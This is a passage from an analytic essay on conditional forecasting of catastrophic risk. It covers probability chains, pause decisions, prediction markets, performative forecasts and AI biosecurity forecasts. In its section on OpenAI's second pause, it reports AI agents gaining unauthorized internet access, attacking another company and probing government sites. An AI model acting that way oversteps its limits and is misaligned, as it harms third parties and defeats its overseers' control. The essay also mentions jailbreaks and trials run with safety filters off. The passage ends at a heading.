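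Leaving out routes to disaster makes a risk estimate too low. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small selection of scenarios. A lower bound can help in comparing safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that analysts add scenarios by alternating between inventing catastrophes and estimating their probabilities and costs. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act provides a precedent, since it requires insurers to estimate the losses from attacks that have never happened.

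Grossi illustrates option uncertainty with a failed ban on powerful AI. An alarming accident leads to a ban and funding disappears, but someone eventually builds powerful AI anyway, mostly by having AI improve itself. By then, methods of overseeing AI are out of date because research has stalled. A chain that includes only whether a ban succeeded would not distinguish this world from one where nobody had tried a ban.

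Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of failing if nobody attempts a ban, and an 80% chance if someone attempts one and it fails. The probability that oversight fails, given no effective ban, then depends on how likely an attempt was. An analyst who notices this difference can solve the problem by splitting the "no effective ban" milestone into "no attempt" and "failed attempt".

An earlier failure can also remove a later option. People might oversee powerful AI mainly by using other AI systems, which works only if they can trust those systems. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on this method, a failure to align AI cuts that chance from 50% to 25%, and the risk of doom rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula accounts for this because it asks for conditional probabilities, but a person with no strong views can easily write down 50% for every step without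 working out what the earlier failures imply.

### One name for several events

Two forecasters may also condition on different events without noticing. Some researchers define AGI by tests, such as whether an AI can pass as human under hostile questioning. Others prefer to ask about transformative AI, defined by its effect on the world, such as very rapid economic growth or great destruction. Growiec and Prettner require transformative AI to outperform people at every valuable task, while Carlsmith's APS systems need to outperform people at only some.

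Researchers disagree about the order in which APS systems, AGI and transformative AI will arrive. Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI. Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, expected AGI first and transformative AI last.

A conditional estimate can change severalfold depending on how its condition is defined. Suppose two people agree that there is a 4% chance of an AI catastrophe and that it could happen only after AI reaches "human level". One defines that level with an easy test that AI has an 80% chance of passing, so the risk given human-level AI is 4% / 80% = 5%. The other uses a strict test that AI has a 20% chance of passing, so their estimate is 4% / 20% = 20%.

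If a milestone such as transformative AI is defined by its impact, and great destruction counts, then any sufficiently destructive AI catastrophe meets the definition, even if a fairly limited system caused it. The risk given transformative AI will then look high partly because of the definition.

A group of researchers discussing a computer version of Carlsmith's chain had trouble with its trillion-dollar damage milestone. It didn't fit naturally into some of their scenarios, in which AI gained power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. They also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the total. They suggested splitting the equally vague "advanced capabilities" into separate milestones for measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. That would help forecasters condition on the same event, but it would add milestones to the chain.

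### More paths than anyone can consider

Ten milestones that each happen or don't can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A forecaster who spent one minute on each combination would need about 17 hours. Describing how the tenth milestone depends on the other nine takes 512 conditional probabilities, one for every combination of earlier results. If each milestone can instead happen in any of five periods or never, there are about 60 million combinations.

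The order in which AI systems gain abilities can also affect the risk. If they understand their own situation before they can plan well, they may get caught making clumsy attempts to manipulate people, and that warning could reduce the later risk. If dangerous skills come first, a system with little understanding of the world might still design a biological weapon. Either order can lead to the same kind of APS system, but how well prepared the world is for it would depend on which came first.

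A simple chain follows a single path and needs only ten numbers, but each number is an average over everything the chain leaves out. Carlsmith's fourth premise covers worlds where developers already use trustworthy AI for defence, worlds where smaller accidents have frightened governments into acting, and worlds where a dangerous system appears without warning. Few people who estimate its probability will have considered all of these.

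A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it directly affects. If each of the ten milestones depends directly on no more than two earlier ones, 35 probabilities are enough, compared with 1,023 for the full set of combinations. Fewer probabilities are needed because the network leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that one event does not directly affect another. The US-China model, for example, had no direct arrow from a war over Taiwan to a nuclear exchange.

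Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, although this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and estimating how closely each pair is linked may add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good reason to use fewer steps.

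### When uncertainty multiplies

Even if everyone agrees on the steps, uncertainty about their probabilities can make the average risk very different from the typical one. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. If the two probabilities are independent of each other, there are four equally likely cases.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Risk of catastrophe |
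|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

The average risk is 25%, but the median is only 0.99%. One very low probability makes the whole product very low, because the other probabilities in the chain can't exceed 100%.

Bates argued in 2022 that most people who estimate AI risk overlook this. In his survey, 42 people answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed AGI had been invented. The average answers for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. He then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, and their ordinary average was 9.7%.

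When steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, however widely the estimates vary, so uncertainty alone did not reduce the average. The 18.7% figure is higher than the 9.7% figure because it uses a different kind of average for each step.

Bates mixed answers from different people, which treated the steps as independent, and he admitted that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the two-step example, if a shared hidden factor made both probabilities 1% or both 99%, the average risk would rise from 25% to 49%. The survey answers were correlated in a similar way. When he later multiplied each person's own answers, the ordinary average rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean to 2.3%. The comparison is rough because some people had skipped questions, but assuming independence seems to have lowered the average risk estimate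 by more than 40%.

The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. After he dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

The ordinary average is still the right figure for a decision that can't wait. Suppose a precaution would remove all the risk in the two-step example, but its drawbacks would be as bad as a 10% chance of the catastrophe. It is worth taking because the average risk without it is 25%, even though the risk is below 1% in three of the four cases.

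The spread matters when there is time to learn more. Someone who could learn the true probabilities first, and take the precaution only in the high-risk case, would face an average loss equivalent to a 3% risk. Bates recommended funding such research and thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower humanity. This advice withstands scrutiny much better than the 1.6% figure.

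### Likelihood levels and narrower threats

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks the nuclear industry's risk assessment method. The original method combines the failure rates of separate parts, but modern AI systems don't divide neatly into parts, and they may fail in ways their designers never considered.

Their assessors start with an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace how these features could lead to harm, and work backwards from possible harms to the features that would allow them. They break complex scenarios into smaller pieces and choose levels of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures. Each level may span a factor of ten. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and a report card combines the results.

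Broad probability levels suit weak evidence, but multiplying them still compounds the uncertainty. If the estimates for three steps each span a factor of ten, their product spans a factor of a thousand.

Narrower threats come with better evidence. Cyberattacks are common enough for statistics, and analysts know the usual steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Each model estimates the expected damage per year:

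yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

P(success) is a chain with a step for each tactic the attack requires, such as breaking into a network and then spreading through it. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one worked. They repeat this for AI systems able to solve increasingly difficult security tasks, and compare the results with a baseline without AI. Because the AI's test results affect many steps at once, they act as a shared factor that researchers can observe. The simulation also takes all its numbers from one expert at a time, which preserves the links between answers that Bates's method broke.

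In seven of the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. Human experts worked on only one of the models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and their estimates showed the asymmetry that Bates described. A few very high values pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

The work was slow because each of the nine experts had to make 50 estimates for that one model. For the others, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In two other models, AI appeared to reduce the damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline and left out the extreme losses that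 had raised the baseline's average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and much stronger AI systems have appeared since.

Even in cybersecurity, the evidence may get worse. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Once attackers routinely use AI, it will be hard to find a current baseline for attacks without it. Attackers and defenders also keep adapting to each other, while most models describe one fixed situation.

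### What rough numbers are good for

Some people conclude that these chains make estimates look more precise than they are. Lohn quotes Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, who wants to replace probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that adding detail to a model helps when the data are poor, because the result may look more accurate without being so.

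Others reply that decision-makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before it was destroyed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that numbers make it easier to find the source of a disagreement, as the separate figures for each step did with Thorstad and Kokotajlo.

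The objection that these estimates are falsely precise is strongest when someone treats the total as a measurement. A rule that allowed companies to release AI systems with less than a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of catastrophe would need far more accurate estimates than any current chain can provide. But a government choosing between two safety measures needs to know only which one reduces the risk more. Jackson and colleagues point out that models can give widely different estimates of the expected damage and still produce the same ranking of the measures. That agreement is reassuring if the models have different sources, but much less so if the same few experts, or the same language model, supplied the numbers for all of them.

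## When an earlier step is a decision

Some steps in a chain are decisions, such as ordering a nuclear strike or halting the training of an AI system. People often make these decisions for reasons related to the danger, so learning that a decision was made can change our estimate of the danger. The probability of catastrophe given that training is halted can therefore be very different from the probability if we intervened to halt it.

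### A pause that looks dangerous

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious warning about AI. Developers pause 80% of the time after a warning and 5% of the time without one. If they don't pause, the risk of catastrophe is 40% with a warning and 5% without one. A pause halves the risk in either case.

| World | Share of all worlds | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a pause | 16% | 20% |
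| Warning, no pause | 4% | 40% |
| No warning, but a pause | 4% | 2.5% |
| No warning, no pause | 76% | 5% |

In this example, pausing halves the risk, from 40% to 20% after a warning and from 5% to 2.5% without one. Developers pause in 20% of worlds, and four-fifths of those worlds had a warning, so the average risk with a pause is 80% × 20% + 20% × 2.5% = 16.5%. Only 5% of the worlds without a pause had a warning, so the average risk there is 5% × 40% + 95% × 5% = 6.75%. Pausing therefore appears to more than double the risk when only these averages are compared, because developers pause mostly in worlds that had a warning, where the risk is higher.

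To find the effect of pausing, imagine making the same choice in every world, with or without a warning:

Risk if every world pauses = 20% × 20% + 80% × 2.5% = 6%

Risk if no world pauses = 20% × 40% + 80% × 5% = 12%

These are interventional probabilities, written P(B|do(A)). Each is the probability of an outcome B if someone brings about an event A, as opposed to merely learning that A occurred. The 16.5% and the 6% are both averages of a 20% risk in dangerous worlds and a 2.5% risk in the others, with different weights. When developers choose to pause, there has probably been a warning, so the dangerous worlds get a weight of 80% and the average is 16.5%. When someone imposes a pause everywhere, the pause is not evidence of a warning, so those worlds keep their ordinary weight of 20% and the average is 6%.

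A forecaster who expects developers to go on deciding for themselves still needs the conditional figures, which give a total risk of 20% × 16.5% + 80% × 6.75% = 8.7%. Using the interventional figures in the same sum would wrongly give 10.8%. A government deciding whether to order a pause needs the interventional figures, 6% and 12%. If pauses are burdensome, it could also order one after every warning and only then, which would make the risk 8% with no more pauses than before.

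Estimating an interventional probability requires knowing why people make the decision. If careful companies pause more often and also take other precautions, comparing companies that pause with those that don't will make pauses look more effective than they are. A compulsory pause may also work less well than a voluntary one, since an unwilling company might move the work elsewhere.

The same doubt applies to the estimate that war would be more likely if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific, because a deployment would probably follow a worsening crisis. It also applies to Schelling's question about what would have followed a nuclear strike in Korea, since a president willing to order one might have taken other risks.

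### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized internet access. The company stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The earlier pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had tightened its security in August, but the September incident suggested that it had not done enough. The company said it would resume training only with additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on 1 October.

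Someone who heard only that OpenAI had paused was right to become more worried, because the news implied that something had gone wrong. They would have been mistaken to conclude that the pause itself had added to the danger.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure OpenAI announced in August that ties pauses to warnings. Monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. Under a rule like this, almost every emergency pause follows a warning.

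Comparing companies doesn't solve the problem. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities were outpacing safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a report it had just published. If OpenAI later had more incidents than Anthropic, the reason might be a difference between their models that existed before either company decided anything.

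A company helps forecasters by publishing its reasons. Once they know about a warning, they can estimate what would happen after it with and without a pause. In the invented example, those estimates are 20% with a pause and 40% without one. But the company may know more than it has disclosed. Kahn noted that the September incident might not be the full extent of the problem, since the research firm Transluce had found signs of another one that weekend.

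### Betting on decisions

A contract in a prediction market typically pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% probability. A conditional market works the same way but refunds every bet unless some other event happens first. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that such markets could guide decisions. The slides for his talk *Conditional Markets* compare the price of a war contract if the United States moves troops with the price if it doesn't. Under the system of government Hanson calls "futarchy", voters choose the goals, and the government uses betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them.

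In the pause example, a contract on catastrophe would cost 16.5 cents conditional on a pause and 6.75 cents conditional on no pause, assuming traders could still collect their winnings. If a government mistook this difference for the effect of pausing, it would ban pauses, and the risk would rise from 8.7% to 12%.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this objection in June 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Dynomight imagines markets on nuclear war, conditional on President Trump sending American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would rightly consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. They would also reason that a president who had taken this step might be inclined to take other dangerous ones, and the price would reflect both considerations. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with first describing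 the general problem.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't remove the bias. Dynomight describes two coins, with a market for each. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

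Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect to learn before trading ends whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the traders who bought it will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market with real traders, who bid coin B up to about 90%, according to the platform's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

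Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts would make people always bet what they believe, as long as the market cancels bets when the price is too low. Two traders might agree completely about what will happen if the bets stand, but disagree about what the coin would have done in cases where the market cancels them. Every contract is then worth the same to both traders, so no price can reveal the disagreement.

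In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price of coin B is badly biased and that relying on it would be a mistake. He argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. Organisers can prevent this by letting insiders trade and announcing the time of a decision just before it happens, or by making the decision at random. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can hold a new market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

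In the pause example, if traders knew about a warning, they would set the prices at 20 cents with a pause and 40 cents without one, and the comparison would be correct. But OpenAI's procedure gives staff only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which leaves little time for a market, and few companies would want employees betting on secret security incidents. The decision to resume training suits Hanson's method much better, because a company can publish its evidence and set a date for the decision. Random decisions would be hard to defend for anything as serious as sending troops, though a regulator could randomly choose which AI systems get an extra inspection.

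Supporters of these markets can also overlook the bias. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) uses an election in Maine as an example. After a scandal, the probability that a Democratic candidate would withdraw rose by 87 percentage points, and the party's chance of winning rose by nine, from 54% to 63%. Dividing nine by 0.87 gives an estimated gain of about ten points from replacing the candidate. The post acknowledges that this assumes the scandal didn't affect the party's chances in any other way. If the scandal also lowered those chances by two points, the gain from replacing the candidate was nearly 13.

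The post argues that a conditional market would have shown before the scandal how much the candidate would hurt the party. But candidates often withdraw because of scandals, so the price conditional on a withdrawal would have included the damage a scandal does to the party.

The bias can also make an option look too good. A commenter on Dynomight's post imagined a market on cancer treatments in which one option is to amputate the left leg. Medical tests have a 1% chance of showing this is the best treatment. Traders can safely bid up the amputation option because they expect a refund if the tests show anything else. Drastic measures against a catastrophe could look attractive for the same reason. The commenter thought traders would correct the price once the option had a real chance of winning, so the market might still choose well. The two-coin experiment shows that this correction can fail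 while traders wait for decisive news.

Manifold's newsletter compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which election designers have to guard against but which is hardly a reason to abolish elections. It also describes a test of futarchy in which traders used markets to choose moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3. This is very weak evidence for futarchy, because someone choosing at random would win such a match about half the time.

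The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices like any other statistics that might mislead them about causes. For a decision about catastrophic risk, the prices deserve much more weight when traders know what the decision-makers know.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the autumn of 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops at Kherson. President Biden reportedly spoke of nuclear "Armageddon" after a briefing on this intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment says the fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in early 2025 that even a rise in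 the risk from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious, and that this was partly why the United States was reluctant to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons.

Russian troops withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 without being encircled, so nobody can check the 50% estimate. It may also have gone out of date because people acted on it. If the warnings to Moscow worked, an encirclement in November would have been less likely to lead to nuclear use than one in October.

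A forecast that influences its own outcome is called performative. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, count such a forecast as correct if it matches the probability that results from announcing it. Sometimes no correct forecast exists. In their simplified Covid-19 example, the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents that outcome. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many.

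If the government responds more gradually, a correct forecast can exist but may not be very useful. Suppose the real risk is 60% × (1 − forecast), so a higher forecast produces a stronger response. The only correct forecast is 37.5%, because 60% × 62.5% = 37.5%. Someone who sees only that figure can't tell that the risk would be 60% if nobody responded.

Conditional forecasts can solve this problem. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can predict high infections without distancing and low infections with it, and both predictions stay correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues cite the IPCC, which predicts temperatures separately for different levels of future pollution.

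The solution works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated condition, and no hidden cause affects both the condition and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues express this requirement with a causal diagram, which shows what can affect what. They prove that the diagram guarantees a correct conditional forecast only if the condition blocks every connection between the forecast and the outcome.

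The Kherson estimate didn't meet this requirement because it was conditional only on an encirclement, and the American warnings could change what Putin would do after one. The agencies would have needed separate estimates for an encirclement with and without a warning to Moscow.

The 16.5% risk given a pause would also be wrong if developers paused for a different reason, because the warning is a hidden cause of both the pause and the catastrophe. Suppose publicity about AI risk persuaded developers to pause 80% of the time, whether or not there was a warning. A pause would no longer indicate a warning, and the risk given a pause would fall from 16.5% to 6%. The forecasts that take the warning into account, 20% with one and 2.5% without, would still be correct.

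Forecasters may also have a reason to be dishonest when their conditional forecasts influence a decision. Under the Brier score, forecasters normally expect the best score when they report what they believe. But if a forecast influences a decision, only the forecast for the chosen option gets a score, so a forecaster may misreport to steer the decision toward the option that is easier to predict.

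Suppose a cautious policy leaves a 30% risk of disaster and a reckless one leaves a 95% risk. An honest forecaster whose client chooses caution has an expected Brier score of 30% × 70% = 0.21, where lower is better. A dishonest forecaster could correctly report 95% for the reckless policy but claim 99% for the cautious one. The client would then choose the reckless policy, and the forecaster's expected score would improve to 95% × 5% = 0.0475. The lie would go undetected because the client would never try the cautious policy.

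Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and offer two remedies. When the forecast guides a client's decision, the client can reward the forecaster partly for how well things turn out and partly by an ordinary score, suitably scaled. Alternatively, the client can estimate how far the forecast was from the probability it brought about. For a yes-or-no event and squared errors, this takes at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast, which is feasible for traffic jams but not for a nuclear war.

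### Scoring forecasts of interventions

Researchers can rerun a simulation to see what a different decision would have done, which they can't do with history. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) stop a simulated world, give AI models a written report on it, and ask what will happen next. They then run the world forward about a thousand times from the same point to find the true probabilities.

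Their benchmark does score forecasts of interventions. In four simulated regions of 5,000 people each, a disease spreads for 20 days. The models predict how many more people will catch it by day 40 and by day 60 if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population is vaccinated on day 21. The vaccine cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The score measures how much worse a forecast is than one based on the true probabilities, so zero is perfect.

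The average score (lower is better) was 1.08 with 25% vaccinated, 0.69 with 50% and 0.34 with 90%. The models probably did best at 90% because few people catch the disease when nearly everyone is vaccinated, which leaves less to predict. A simple baseline that ignored the vaccination scored 2.86, and all 23 models that answered every question beat it. More capable models generally did better. The average error grew from 153 people at day 40 to 191 at day 60.

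These results suggest that AI models can predict the effects of an intervention when they know the rules of the system. But when there was no vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat a forecast made by putting the numbers in the report into standard epidemic equations. A forecaster estimating the effect of a pause in AI development has no such equations.

The benchmark also tests ordinary conditional forecasts, using a strategy game in which five civilisations compete. The models predict an event, learn a true fact about the later game, and predict the event again. When the fact mattered, they moved their estimates in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. On average, learning the fact didn't make their forecasts more accurate. Poor starting estimates were a large part of the problem. Someone who knew the true starting probabilities and ignored the new fact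 would have had an average squared error of 0.015, compared with the models' 0.119.

Lee and colleagues asked the two types of question in different simulations, so their results don't show whether a model can tell an intervention from an observation. A better test would add a health authority that vaccinates people only when infections are rising fast. Regions with vaccination would then often have more infections than regions without it, just as worlds with a pause had more catastrophes. A good forecaster would give different answers depending on whether the authority had chosen to vaccinate or the researchers had imposed vaccination at random.

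### Decisions that move several risks at once

During the Cuban missile crisis, some of President Kennedy's advisers favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster. Others wanted the lowest risk of nuclear war, even if that made the missiles more likely to stay. The Carnegie Endowment takes this account from a history by James Blight and David Welch, who call the two groups hawks and doves. To compare the options properly, an adviser had to consider both the chance of removing the missiles and the chance of nuclear war.

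Delaying advanced AI also changes more than one risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between risks that accumulate for as long as the world remains vulnerable, such as asteroid strikes or nuclear war, and risks that come once, at a transition such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. A delay gives researchers more time to make that transition safe, but it also exposes the world to more years of the accumulating risks, which a well-aligned superintelligence might have removed.

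McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. He concluded that delay is worthwhile if all other existential risks together add less than about 1% a year. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001% a year.

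Treating the two risks as a chain gives a somewhat different answer. If *h* is the yearly accumulating risk, *t* the number of years until superintelligence and *a* the one-time risk when it arrives, then:

P(no catastrophe) = (1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *a*)

Waiting one year lowers *a* from 50% to 49%, so it helps if (1 − *h*) × 51% is more than 50%, which is true for any *h* below about 2%. The limit is twice McAleese's because a catastrophe during the delay makes no difference in the half of cases where AI would have caused one anyway.

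Ord's estimates for the century were one in six for all existential risks and one in ten for AI, which leaves about 7% for everything else, or 0.07% a year. At that rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by just 0.035 percentage points. The case for delay therefore depends mainly on whether it would make AI safer at all. Researchers may learn little until they can study more advanced systems. If only the most careful companies stop, less careful ones may reach superintelligence first. McAleese also warns that the risk from AI could increase because of a war or a stock of unused computing power, which might allow very sudden progress once development resumed.

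Delaying superintelligence can also change the order in which the world faces one-time risks. McAleese gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples of other dangerous technologies. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk, another technology carries a 10% risk, and a well-aligned superintelligence would remove the second risk. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If a delay means the other technology comes first, the total is 1 − 90% × 80% = 28%, and the delay would have to cut the risk from superintelligence to about 11% to bring the total back to 20%.

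## Revising the estimate when a milestone is reached

Forecasters rarely find out whether a conditional forecast was accurate, because most conditions are never met. However, one condition about AI and biology was met within months. Experts had already estimated how much the risk would rise if that happened, so readers can compare the predicted increase with later estimates.

### A promised fivefold increase

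The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

The institute then asked how the answer would change if AI models gained each of 13 capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model did this in early 2026. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

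Most participants thought no model would reach this level until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers decided to check because the predicted increase was so large. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025.

A single forecaster who gave both figures could coherently have given the milestone at most a 20% chance, because the estimate rises fivefold if it is reached. That maximum assumes no risk without the milestone. If the risk without it were 0.2%, the implied chance of the milestone would be about 8%. Someone who expected the milestone after 2030 could easily have given it a chance that low of happening by early 2026, so the forecasts were not obviously inconsistent. The experts were badly wrong about the date, but they could still have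 been right about how much the milestone would raise the risk.

The 20% limit is only a rough guide to what the experts believed, because 0.3% and 1.5% are medians and may come from different people. The table shows three invented experts whose answers have the same medians.

| | Risk today | Risk given the milestone | Highest coherent chance of the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
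| Second expert | 0.3% | 0.4% | 75% |
| Third expert | 1% | 1.5% | 67% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 67% |

Two of the three could think the milestone more likely than not without contradicting themselves.

Experts in the study also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would together remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI.

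### The same estimate after the event

In August 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site told the institute about its ongoing laboratory trial. Before the results came out, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial and about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate of that risk was again 0.3%. The milestone had already been reached, so the estimate should have been about 1.5% if the earlier experts were right about the milestone's effect and nothing else had changed.

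The two surveys had different panels, which could matter because estimates vary so much. The middle half of the second panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. But chance differences between the panels are not enough to explain the gap. If the second panel had come from the same population as the first and everyone had revised as promised, about half of the 77 people would have said 1.5% or more. About three-quarters said 1% or less. The institute may have recruited a more sceptical group the second time, but their scepticism would have had to cancel a fivefold increase almost exactly.

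The second survey also defined the outcome more broadly, counting any outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Adding another way to qualify can only raise the probability, which makes the gap harder to explain.

Safeguards could explain more. If forecasters in late 2025 expected both of the measures in the study to be in place by 2028, an estimate near 0.4% would be reasonable. However, the experts' 1.5% estimate should already have included the effect of whatever protections they thought likely once a model passed the test, so only safeguards they had not expected should lower it. A company's protections also do nothing about models that anyone can download and modify.

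Alternatively, the test may have seemed less informative once a model had passed it. An expert who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have pictured the AI of the 2030s, reliable in many other ways and familiar to millions of people. The question specified early 2026, but someone who thought that date almost impossible would have had trouble imagining a model passing that early. The model that passed was o3, which many of the forecasters could try. They still thought it could help novices, and expected AI to more than double the share who succeeded in Active Site's trial.

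The original 1.5% may have been too high. The experts gave a lower figure, 1.25%, for a world in which half of all non-experts could make influenza. This is odd, because being able to make a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than a score on a written test is, and one would expect it to raise the estimate more. The answers are not strictly contradictory, since a model that passes the test might also help trained scientists, which the influenza question leaves out.

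The most plausible explanations seem to be an overestimate and a test that had become less informative, though safeguards may also have contributed. To distinguish these from the effect of changing the panel, the institute would have had to survey the original 68 people again and ask each of them why any new figure differed from the one they had said they would give.

### A trial with 153 novices

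Active Site's trial came closer to measuring the danger than a written test does. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to build a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

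The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. Parry and colleagues caution that these groups were small.

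The result is strong evidence against the forecast for the AI group. If each person with AI had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The 12% forecast for the other group was not far from what happened, since five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time if that forecast were correct.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about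 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range.

### How the forecasters revised

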